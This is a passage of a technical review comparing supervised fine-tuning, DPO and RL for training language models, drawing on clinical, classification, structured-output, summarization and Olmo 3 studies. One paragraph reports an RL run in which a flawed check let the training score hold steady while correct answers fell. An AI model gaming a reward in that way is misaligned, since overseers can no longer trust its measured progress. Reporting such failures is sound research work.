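The paper gives two figures for Mistral after SFT on who should reply, 0.52 and 0.58. DPO improved on either one.

Savage and colleagues tested five outcomes, so they required a P value below .01. DPO's gains over SFT met this standard in both models for clinical reasoning, summarizing and deciding who should reply. Only Llama 3 gained on judging urgency. DPO made no significant difference on the infection task.

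All the training ran on a single A100. For classification, 1,000 steps took about 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO. For summaries, 1,000 steps took about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO. DPO therefore took 2.5 times as long as SFT for classification and 3.2 times as long for summaries, while the operation count predicts 2.7. DPO came after SFT, so 1,000 steps of each took 70 minutes in total for classification and 210 for summaries, or 3.5 and 4.2 times as long as SFT alone. The runs were still short, and the physicians' time probably cost far more than the GPU.

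### Tasks with fixed labels

SFT nearly solved the infection task with 300 examples, which left DPO few mistakes to correct. On triage, neither model improved significantly on either label after SFT on 1,300 messages, but DPO then raised scores on the label for who should reply by a wide margin.

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens "simple word-association reasoning", while DPO's negative examples let a model recognize more complex patterns. The triage task is poor evidence for this claim because each question had only two possible labels, so the negative examples gave the model no new information about the messages.

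A simpler explanation is that the DPO models trained for longer. DPO began where SFT had finished and went through the same messages again. No model was given the same extra GPU time for more SFT, so the experiment can't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of further training. DPO with a low $\beta$ also keeps learning from examples that SFT has largely stopped learning from. The search for DPO also covered more settings, with up to 12 combinations of three $\beta$ values and four learning rates, compared with four settings for SFT. A longer SFT run, or one with a learning rate above $10^{-5}$, the highest tried, might have produced some of the gain.

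Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, ran SFT until it stopped improving. They trained GPT-2, an old model with only 124 million parameters, to judge whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They had 283,011 labeled examples. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the other label the rejected one.

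| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | 89.87% |
| DPO alone | 89.46% |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Adding DPO to nearly finished SFT gained 0.18 percentage points, or about 73 of the 40,430 examples in the development set. Each result comes from a single run, and Feng and Yang used the same development set to pick the best pass, so another run could easily change the ranking.

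DPO alone worked almost as well as SFT, with no sign of a cold start. This is expected with only two possible labels, because the two losses are then nearly the same. GPT-2 had a small output layer with one score per label, so it couldn't produce any other output. The DPO loss as written in the paper also leaves out the reference model, so it differs from the SFT loss only by the factor $\beta$, which was 0.2. The experiment is good evidence that preference pairs add little to two-way labels, but weak evidence about DPO on free text.

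Other choices had a larger effect. After three passes of SFT, full fine-tuning reached 89.24%, and the best LoRA setting reached 86.34%. LoRA didn't save any time either, because computation rather than memory was the bottleneck on the H100s. The number of labels mattered most of all:

| Labeled examples | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|
| 2,830 | 78.7% |
| 28,300 | 83.9% |
| 283,000 | 88.7% |

For a classification task like this one, labeling more examples is likely to help more than adding a preference stage. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning may be smaller in larger models, which Feng and Yang didn't test.

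Preference tuning can also do much worse than SFT at predicting labels. *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) used transcripts from a set of 189 interviews to predict one of four labels combining anxiety and depression. The labels came from brief screening scores, not diagnoses. The comparison included SFT, three preference methods and BERT, a small, older model that classifies text instead of generating it. Arcan ran SFT and the preference methods with both LoRA and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory.

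Arcan's main measure was macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the four labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 counts each label by how often it occurs. Some preference runs also used rebalanced training data, to reduce the effect of some labels being much more common than others. These are the best runs:

| Method | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.66 |
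| SFT | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| DPO, rebalanced | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| ORPO, rebalanced | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| KTO, with or without rebalancing | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Rebalanced ORPO had the highest macro-F1, but the improvement may come from the rebalancing, since Arcan didn't rebalance the data for SFT. Averaged over several runs, rebalanced ORPO with LoRA scored only slightly higher than the steadiest SFT setting (0.33 compared with 0.32). SFT had a higher weighted F1, and it also had a higher macro-F1 when the task was only to detect anxiety (0.70, compared with 0.64 for ORPO and 0.60 for rebalanced DPO).

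KTO failed completely, with an average recall of exactly 0.25, which is what a model gets by giving every transcript the same one of four labels. Its precision of 0.079 also fits this, since about 32% of transcripts have that label and averaging over the four labels divides that figure by four.

DPO's weak result without rebalancing contrasts with the Quora experiment, where DPO alone nearly matched SFT. Having four labels instead of two may partly explain this, because each preference pair rules out only one of the three wrong labels. A model that writes its label as text can also shift probability to words that aren't labels, which GPT-2 couldn't do with its two-score output layer.

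### Structured output

Many business tasks need output in a strict form, such as a call to another program or a document with its headings and tables marked. Recent studies of these tasks mostly compare SFT with RL, and the RL rewards usually come from a program or a scoring rule. These studies show where SFT falls short, but they don't test preference tuning.

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) studied models that turn requests in several languages into API calls, the commands one program sends to another. SFT performed strongly, and RL methods such as GRPO brought small but consistent gains. RL helped most with APIs or arguments that the model hadn't seen in training, and when the model also had to keep its general reasoning ability. This makes sense because the right call is usually fixed, so a demonstration gives the model the whole answer, and RL can add more when the model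 has to apply the pattern to something new.

*Dissecting Post-Training* reported a different result for long documents, which models converted into Markdown, a plain-text format for headings, tables and formulas. SFT brought only limited improvement when the model had to write the Markdown directly, and RL improved the final quality much more. SFT was better at teaching layout and formatting rules, RL was better at correcting the text, tables and formulas, and the best results came from using SFT first and then RL.

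The SFT loss may explain part of this. It adds up the errors over all tokens, so one wrong digit in a table on a 2,000-token page affects only one of 2,000 terms. A reward can count the whole table cell as wrong. For a short API call, getting most of the tokens right is much closer to getting the answer right.

Leung (2026), in *Why SFT learned the words but GRPO learned the rules*, describes a small case in which SFT taught a model the answers but not when to use them. The model, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), had to give the official tags for building equipment. After SFT, it gave the right tag when the question included the word "tag", but without that word it invented a plausible name for the same item, "SupplyAirStaticPressureSetpoint". More SFT did not fix this, but a quarter of a pass of GRPO did, using about 250 lines of code that Leung wrote to score the answers.

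This is one practitioner's experience, and the scoring code gave the model information about the naming rules that the demonstrations may have lacked. Demonstrations with several phrasings of the request for each tag might also have fixed the problem.

In August 2026, Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* compared the gains from GRPO after SFT on structured generation, controlling for difficulty. It found that room for improvement after SFT was not enough by itself for RL to help.

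One reason may be that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers get the same score. If each answer is simply right or wrong, and the model is right with probability $p$, then the chance that $n$ answers include at least one of each is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight answers per prompt, a model that is right 30% of the time produces a useful mix of right and wrong answers on 94% of prompts. A model that is right only 1% of the time does so on 8%. The weaker model has more room to improve, but its answers provide much less training signal for GRPO. Partial credit, such as a point for each correct field in a form, would reduce this problem. Preference pairs made from a model's own answers have a similar limit.

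### Open answers with one right result

On exam questions and database queries, the model writes its own answer, but people or a program can still check whether the result is right. On a clinical reasoning task of this kind, Savage and colleagues found that DPO raised accuracy by seven to eight percentage points over SFT, or about 30 more correct answers out of 410.

Their explanation has more support here than in triage. A wrong exam option is a diagnosis or treatment that the exam writers thought might tempt a student, so the rejected answers showed which mistakes were tempting, and the demonstrations did not. But DPO also trained for longer, and SFT was never run with the same amount of compute, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from the rejected answers.

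The models may also have learned less than the task's name suggests. The reference answers were the correct exam options, without the steps from symptoms to diagnosis. Some of the gain from SFT, especially Llama 3's rise from 7% to 28%, may have come from learning what kind of answer to give. In the fixed-budget study, where the mathematics demonstrations included worked steps, the best mix of SFT and DPO was only modestly better than SFT alone.

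If a program can check the answer, a team can use RLVR instead of DPO. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is a good example because different queries can return the same correct table. SFT trains the model toward the one query in the demonstration and makes the alternatives less likely, whereas RLVR can run each query the model writes and reward any that returns the correct table.

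Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* to train a model to exceed human accuracy on BIRD, a test of translating plain-language questions into SQL. People score 92.96%, while general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 score in the mid-80s.

The researchers had experts verify the training set and also changed the reward, because a query can return the right rows without matching what the user asked for. For instance, a query that fails to exclude closed accounts still gives the right total if the test database has none. RLVR therefore required expert time here too, even though a program did the checking during training.

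A bad check can make a model worse while training seems to be going well. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from RL post-training, describes a run in which the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. It recommends RL only when a program can verify the outcome, the task depends on judgment or strategy, and the team either wants to do better than its demonstrations or has no good ones. Otherwise, it recommends staying with SFT.

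### Text judged by quality

Preference alignment most clearly outperforms SFT on tasks where people judge the whole text. The best-known result is from the 2020 paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which labelers compared models' summaries with those written by Reddit posters. The labelers preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model and 43% of the time for an SFT model ten times as large.

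The SFT model was trained to imitate the posters' summaries, and a perfect imitation would win against them about half the time. Its 43% win rate was already fairly close to that limit, so making the model larger couldn't have helped much. RLHF could exceed 50% because its training signal was labelers' preferences rather than the posters' summaries. Labelers also rated the RLHF summaries higher on every aspect of quality they considered, especially coverage of the important points.

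Better demonstrations can raise the limit for SFT. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) started with summaries written by a model, had people write comments on 100 of them, and had a model revise the summaries using the comments. SFT on the best revisions produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time. These are the results for the alternatives:

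| Model | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| SFT on the revised summaries | 51% |
| SFT on the original summaries | 44% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| GPT-3 | 19% |

The margin of error was about five points in each case. InstructGPT's RLHF training was for following instructions in general, and even SFT on unrevised summaries did better on this task. The 51% isn't directly comparable with the 61% from 2020, since the studies used different judges and models. But the result shows that people's judgments can improve a model without preference tuning, if a team uses them to write better answers and then runs SFT on those answers.

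In the clinical study, DPO's advantage on summaries was statistically significant but small, at 0.13 and 0.10 points on the five-point scale. The grading may also have favored DPO, because GPT-4 both wrote the chosen summaries and graded the results. Llama 2 wrote the rejected summaries, so DPO trained the models to write more like GPT-4 and less like Llama 2. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to its own style, DPO would score better even if its summaries were no more useful to a physician.

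The gap can be much larger for open-ended chat, as it was in He and colleagues' comparison of DPO with its SFT baseline.

Preference pairs don't help much if the model is too weak for the task. Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. They had 131 sonnets for SFT, and for DPO they paired Shakespeare's lines with GPT-2's own attempts. After SFT, one attempt included the line "Who liped in assent to kiss each other's burs."

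They scored the continuations with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a text shares with a reference. With 97 preference pairs, DPO raised the score by 0.19, to 41.94. At the sampling setting they used, the SFT model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 across random seeds, so the gain could easily be chance. Making 325 pairs from 65 sonnets gave no improvement.

The measure also suits poetry poorly, since a good continuation that differs from Shakespeare's would score badly. Still, a model this small probably learns little about what makes a good sonnet from pairs that contrast Shakespeare with garbled verse.

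### OpenAI's advice on choosing a method

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for customers of its fine-tuning service, recommends methods by type of task:

| Method | Suited to | Not suited to |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Specific formats, structure and tone, complex instructions | Entirely new knowledge, subjective quality |
| DPO | Subjective preferences such as tone and politeness | Completely new tasks, tasks without clear preferences |
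| RL | Complex specialist tasks with measurable results | Tasks where the model has no initial skill |

Much of this fits the evidence. SFT handled layout well in document parsing, and training on human preferences clearly improved summaries. The warning about using RL where the model has no skill also fits, because GRPO requires a mix of good and bad answers. Microsoft gives similar advice for its own service, recommending RL for reasoning and complex rules, such as medical workflows or policy compliance. It says that tens to hundreds of examples are enough to start, but that the work then goes into building a robust grading system.

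The clinical results fit OpenAI's table less well. Board exam questions have right answers, so the table would point to RL, but DPO improved the scores as well. The Quora experiment is also an exception to the advice against DPO for new tasks. GPT-2 learned the task from DPO alone, though probably only because each preference pair amounted to a label.

OpenAI's guide lists tone under both SFT and DPO, but its example doesn't show which is better. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 mini to answer customers in the cheerful voice of a made-up company, Good Vibes Corp. The training used 400 of 500 synthetic preference pairs, each with an enthusiastic answer and a blunt one. A larger model scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 2.525 before training, and DPO raised it by 0.45.

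OpenAI didn't train a model on the enthusiastic answers with SFT for comparison. Those answers would have made good demonstrations, since they consistently show the tone the company wants. GPT-4.1 mini itself wrote them when instructed to be "outrageously friendly", so a company might get the same tone by putting that instruction in every prompt. DPO would be more useful if the company found these answers slightly too cheerful, because a pair of answers can directly show the difference between that tone and the one it wants.

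For most uses, OpenAI recommends running SFT on some of the preferred answers before DPO. Savage and colleagues followed the same order. Their September 2025 paper says OpenAI didn't offer DPO to customers, but OpenAI's guide had already explained in June how to run it.

### Task features that favor SFT

RL with a reward model often does better than training directly on the same preference comparisons, even though the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. Swamy et al. (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, find most support for a generation-verification gap as the explanation, meaning that judging an answer is simpler than producing one. With such a gap, a reward model can learn to judge from relatively little data. RL then only has to search among the models that score well on the reward model, while direct training has to search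 a larger space and needs more data. Direct training includes DPO as well as SFT, so the argument favors RLHF over both.

Sorting messages has almost no gap between checking an answer and producing one. Checking that a message is urgent takes the same skill as labeling it urgent, so a reward model would have to learn the whole task. SFT should therefore do about as well as any other method if it has enough labels. The gap is much larger for summaries, because a reader can notice a missing fact without being able to write a good summary.

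SFT also works well when experts would all write nearly the same answer. Different programmers would probably write the same short API call, so a model that imitates one of them learns what the task requires. Summaries vary from editor to editor, so part of the training on one editor's summaries goes to learning that editor's habits.

The demonstrations need to be as good as the answers the team wants. After SFT, the team can have people compare the model's answers with the demonstrations without knowing which is which. If they prefer the model's answers about half the time, the model has probably learned most of what it can from the demonstrations. The team can stop there if the quality is good enough. Otherwise it needs better demonstrations or a different training signal, and more demonstrations of the same quality are unlikely to help much.

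SFT also suits tasks where new inputs resemble the training examples, such as sorting complaints into a fixed list of categories. If the categories or the available APIs change every month, the model has to apply general rules to cases it hasn't seen, which is where RL helped most with API calls. Demonstrations that cover more kinds of cases may also help, and are worth trying first if they are cheap to collect.

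The mistakes that remain after SFT are often the best guide to what to try next. If most of them are invalid formats or misunderstood labels, more demonstrations of those cases should fix them. If the model sometimes answers a prompt well and sometimes badly, preference tuning or RL can use the contrast between its good and bad answers. If it never gets close to a good answer, it probably needs better demonstrations or a stronger starting model before either method can help.

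## Supervised fine-tuning as the first stage of a general assistant

A general assistant has to chat, write code, solve mathematics problems, follow precise instructions and refuse dangerous requests, all with one set of weights. Developers usually mix demonstrations of all these skills and run SFT on the whole mixture, because a model trained on one skill after another risks forgetting the earlier ones, as Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*. This model can attempt almost any request, and its scores are the baseline for every later stage.

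### Building the mixture

*Olmo 3* documents this work in unusual detail. The team gathered prompts skill by skill, many of them from public datasets, and built separate mixtures for the Think and Instruct models:

| Skill | Think 32B, examples | Instruct, examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 439,108 (19%) | 446,371 (21%) |
| Mathematics and science | 956,813 (42%) | 373,762 (17%) |
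| Code | 669,352 (30%) | 328,614 (15%) |
| Puzzles and checkable reasoning | none | 470,454 (22%) |
| Use of tools | none | 227,579 (11%) |
| Languages other than English | 97,156 (4%) | 99,987 (5%) |
| Safety | 86,224 (4%) | 110,295 (5%) |
| Other | 5,263 (under 1%) | 95,050 (4%) |

Language models wrote most of the answers here, whereas people wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT. For the Think mixture, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B answered most of the mathematics and code questions, and DeepSeek R1 answered the chat and safety prompts. QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers to each problem in one large programming set, and the team kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For prompts with precise instructions, such as a maximum length, a program checked the answers and the team discarded those that didn't comply.

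Tool use needs longer demonstrations, in which a model calls a program and uses the result to choose its next step. The team recorded about 29,000 of these with real search tools, but they covered only 11 functions. The team also added 200,000 in which a language model made up the user's request and the tool's replies and wrote the assistant's part. These covered about 42,600 functions but had fewer of the multi-step searches that make real tool use hard.

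The team then removed examples with unclear licenses, unfinished reasoning or heavy repetition, and answers that mentioned other companies' models. It also cut back on topics that were no use to a text model, such as image generation, and on the many conversations that were little more than a greeting.

Test questions can end up in the training data too, since both often come from the same public collections. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being any better at the skill. To find overlaps, the team looked for shared runs of eight consecutive tokens. For a test question of 27 tokens, which contains 20 such runs, the team removed any training example that contained at least ten of them. The team ignored matches on stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which often match by chance. This method catches copies but would miss a thoroughly reworded question.

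### How data for one skill affects another

Trying every possible mixture at full size would have cost far too much. The team instead took a base mixture of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 of one kind, and trained a separate model on each combination. These are some of the results for the Instruct mixture, using the older OLMo 2 as the starting model:

| Added data | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval+) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Average of 8 tests |
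|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 23.2 | 61.7 | 5.8 | 29.0 |
| Mathematics | 39.7 | 18.3 | 54.0 | 5.4 | 29.3 |
| Code | 28.2 | 26.8 | 57.3 | 5.8 | 28.7 |
| Precise instructions | 42.2 | 14.6 | 74.1 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Real conversations | 32.2 | 23.2 | 59.7 | 19.2 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 28.2 | 14.0 | 56.0 | 6.8 | 27.0 |

Most of the additions improved the skill they were meant for and hurt another. Adding mathematics data lowered the score on precise instructions by nearly eight points. Oddly, precise-instruction data raised the GSM8K score more than mathematics data did, perhaps because the model got better at giving its answer in the form the test required. None of the eight tests measured safety, so the table shows only the harm that safety data did to other skills. The final mixture included some of every kind of data, because nearly every kind had helped on at least one test.

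Dong and colleagues found that the amount of data affects whether training a model on several skills together helps or hurts. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on mathematics, code and chat, separately and together. Training on the mixture generally beat training on one skill alone when they used 1/256 of the data, but did worse when they used all of it. Their explanation is that a model with few examples benefits from almost any demonstration, but once it has plenty for one skill, the data for other skills acts as noise.

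Similar data interfered more than unrelated data. Chat scores barely changed however much mathematics and code data the researchers added, and chat data had equally little effect on mathematics scores. Code scores did fluctuate, probably because the chat data contained some code in a different format.

### Choosing a checkpoint

For the final SFT runs, the Olmo 3 team trained for two passes over the data at several learning rates and used benchmarks to pick the best candidates. The team then asked those models its own questions and read the answers, a step it called a "vibe test". This can catch faults that no benchmark measures, but it depends on the reader's taste.

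Loss on held-out demonstrations can be a poor guide to which SFT checkpoint is best. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although this loss began to rise after the first. Labelers still preferred the models that had trained for longer. A model can get a higher loss by favoring other good wordings. The team chose its final checkpoint by reward model score, which required comparison data as well as demonstrations.

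### What SFT did for InstructGPT

InstructGPT's evaluation is still useful despite its age because the same labelers rated the model before SFT, after SFT and after PPO. Ouyang and colleagues also included GPT-3 with a prompt meant to get it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for such a prompt, and the team added the better one to the start of every request. Labelers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, then prompted GPT-3, then the SFT model, then InstructGPT. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's about 73% of the time.

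Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 demonstrations to produce their SFT baseline. They also fine-tuned it on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks. Labelers preferred the FLAN and T0 models to the baseline only 30% and 27% of the time. Academic collections are full of classification and short questions, which made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%. For a general assistant, how closely the training data matches real requests can matter more than how much data there is.

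Win rates can't be divided into shares for each stage. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, InstructGPT's 73% against the SFT baseline and the FLAN model's 30% would imply that InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. The measured figure was 78%. OpenAI also published some absolute scores, averaged over the model sizes, and these are easier to split:

| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | InstructGPT |
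|---|---|---|---|
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Answers with made-up facts | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

SFT accounted for 76% of the improvement in suitability and 92% of the improvement in toxicity. It accounted for none of the improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA score fell slightly after SFT and then doubled.

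The figures for made-up facts cover tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the text provided. SFT cut the rate by more than four fifths, and the preference stage then reversed over a quarter of that reduction. (The paper gives a slightly higher rate for InstructGPT, 21%.) One possible reason for the reversal is that labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness while producing the training data, and a fuller answer can look more helpful even when some of it is invented. Without the SFT baseline, InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 would have looked like a clear success for preference tuning.

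### Whether SFT teaches more than style

Far fewer than 13,000 demonstrations may be enough. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) describes a large LLaMA model that was fine-tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no preference stage, and performed surprisingly well against assistants with much more training. The paper proposes that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

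Later results from Dong and colleagues fit this well. When they varied the amount of chat data, most of the improvement came with roughly the first thousand examples, and scores rose only slowly from there to the full set of around 100,000.

Koh and colleagues' experiments show that changing the format of a model's answers can greatly raise its score. Before SFT, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 4.0% on multiple-choice science and knowledge questions, where random guessing would earn at least 20%. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 54.6%. The larger model must have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the expected form. After SFT on ten datasets, it scored 74.5%. In mathematics, where its answers were already in an accepted form, its score fell from 68.0% to 66.5%.

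The strong claim that SFT teaches only style fits mathematics and code less well. Dong and colleagues found that mathematics scores kept rising with more data at every model size. For the 33-billion-parameter model, code scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled. Neither skill was close to its limit at a thousand examples.

A defender of LIMA could argue that working in steps is itself a format, and that longer SFT just makes the model better at using it. R1-Zero gives this argument some support because it learned to reason at length without any demonstrations. But if "style" covers every kind of worked solution, LIMA's claim no longer implies that 1,000 examples are enough.

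*Olmo 3* reports a comparison that makes the reply harder to defend. The team trained two Instruct models with the same ordinary SFT, but first gave one of them a round of SFT on reasoning. That model scored 5.6 points higher on mathematics problems and 4.9 higher on code, but only 0.1 higher on chat. Both models gave short answers with no visible reasoning, in much the same style, so the extra demonstrations must have changed something other than style. They could still have made it easier to use an ability that pretraining had only partly formed.

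A small, carefully chosen dataset may be enough for conversation, but performance in mathematics and code usually improves with much more data.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

Lambert recounts that by 2024, open recipes such as Tülu 3 had added RLVR to the stages of InstructGPT. Olmo 3 follows the same pattern and reuses many of Tülu 3's prompts. In Olmo 3's RL stage, programs check answers to mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following tasks, but a language model scores answers in general chat, so the stage isn't purely RLVR.

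*Olmo 3* gives scores on 20 tests for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. Averaged by skill, they are:

| Skill | Tests | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 27.7 | 44.6 | 65.3 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 57.1 | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Code | 3 | 59.2 | 66.3 | 68.8 |
| Precise instructions | 2 | 58.7 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 48.0 | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| Chat | 1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
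| Use of tools | 3 | 62.3 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Safety | 1 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| All tests | 20 | 52.1 | 61.4 | 66.2 |

DPO added 9.3 of the 14.1 points gained after SFT (66%), and RL added the rest. Mathematics accounted for 86% of RL's net gain, and RL reversed more than a third of DPO's improvement in chat. Safety was highest after SFT alone.

The published scores for the base models come from a different set of tests, so SFT's own share can't be worked out in the same way. The shares for the later stages vary a good deal across the family:

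| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | DPO's share of the gain | RL's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 68% | 32% |
| 32B Instruct | 52.1 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B Think | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 | 44% | 56% |
| 32B Think, first release | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 53% | 47% |
| 32B Think, longer RL | 69.7 | 71.7 | 76.3 | 30% | 70% |

The last two rows are for the same model, with the same SFT and DPO. After the first release, the team extended RL from 750 steps to 2,300, and DPO's share dropped from 53% to 30%. A stage's share therefore depends on how much training the developers did in the other stages.

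The gain from later stages also depends on the SFT model. The Think models gained only about four to seven points after SFT, because SFT on long reasoning had already given them most of their final performance. The Instruct models gained 10 to 14. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% after SFT on reasoning. After a second round of SFT taught the Instruct version to answer directly, it scored 8.2%. DPO and RL raised its score to 57.9%. Much of the gain shown in the table for DPO and RL probably comes from restoring an ability that the second round of SFT had suppressed. Some of it may also come from longer answers, which raise scores on tests like this one.

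In the 32-billion-parameter Think model, DPO lowered the average score on tests of precise instruction-following from 60.5 after SFT to 57.5, and the longer RL run then raised it to 81.0. The chat score rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with DPO, then fell back to 69.1 after the RL run.

### Which stage sets the opinions a model expresses

Benchmarks like these measure ability, but users also ask assistants questions that have no correct answer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how models' answers to such questions changed during SFT and preference tuning. They selected 550 questions on 11 topics from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

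At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these into one distribution per topic. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. If $v(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$, the drift in a stage of training is

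$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(s) - v_{\text{before}}(s)$$

They also recorded how early in the stage each stance got close to its highest or lowest level.

SFT quickly changed the opinions the models expressed, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, left that probability almost unchanged but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the most common stance in each dataset, although neither dataset's makers had set out to teach opinions. Of the relevant answers, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

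The researchers then ran PPO, DPO and SimPO on two popular sets of preference pairs. These are the changes in the probability of a supportive answer with one of them, UltraFeedback:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems too strong. SimPO's shift on climate change is larger than the shift from SFT on Alpaca on immigration, though the comparison is rough because the topics differ. It would be fairer to describe the changes in the table as smaller and less consistent than SFT's.

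They attribute the limited movement to ordinary preference pairs, in which the two answers usually take the same position and differ in wording, tone or length. To test this, they had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and labeled the same side as preferred throughout. When support was preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When opposition was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which had been rare after SFT. PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model probably kept the model from changing, since weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

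Preference tuning can therefore change the opinions a model expresses, but the usual datasets contain little that would change them. A company that cares which positions its assistant takes should first check the SFT data, including the tendencies of whatever model wrote the answers. The experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the stance a model takes in a short answer only partly measures its values.

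Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which Engels, Conmy and colleagues report a similar pattern for the safety behavior of Google's Gemini models. The Olmo 3 results only partly fit this pattern. Its 32-billion-parameter Instruct model was safest after SFT, but the Think model's safety score rose from 64.8 after SFT to 83.6 after the longer RL run.

### SFT in the recipes of 2026

The order of SFT, preference tuning and RL has since become more complicated, and SFT is not always just the first stage. For DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, the developers ran SFT on reasoning examples, then RL, then SFT again, then more RL. The second round of SFT used rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers and the developers keep the best ones as demonstrations.

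In a talk in November 2026, Lambert described a newer recipe that Xiaomi introduced with its model MiMo-V2-Flash. DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it. Developers first train one general SFT model. They then make several copies and turn each into a specialist in one area, such as mathematics or code, using further SFT and then RL. Finally, they use the specialists as teachers for a single model, which they release.

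The last step is on-policy distillation. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher for that subject computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. In the usual form of the method, the training signal for a token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the signal is +0.69, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student gave it 0.5, the signal is −2.3, and training makes it less probable. Each token in the student's answer gets its own score, whereas RLVR usually gives one score for the whole answer.

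This recipe probably appeals to developers because the specialists don't share weights until the final step, which avoids some of the conflicts between skills. When the Olmo 3 team ran RL directly on a base model with a mix of four kinds of task, performance improved on every kind, but less than it did when the model was trained on that kind alone.

The shared SFT model still matters because it gives all the specialists the same conversation format and basic behavior, so their feedback to the student is less likely to conflict on matters unrelated to their subjects. If the student also starts from that model, the specialists can usefully correct its answers from the start. But a fault in the shared model, such as an unwanted opinion learned from its demonstrations, could pass to every specialist.

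### What the SFT baseline is for

Each later stage costs money and can make some skills worse, so developers need to know what the model could do without that stage. For Olmo 3 32B Instruct, DPO used about 84 GPU-hours per point gained and RL about 1,180, calculated from the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues measured for each final run. The scores for the skills a developer needs matter more than these averages. RL was clearly worth running for a mathematics tutor, but a company that wanted a good conversationalist would have done better to stop after DPO.

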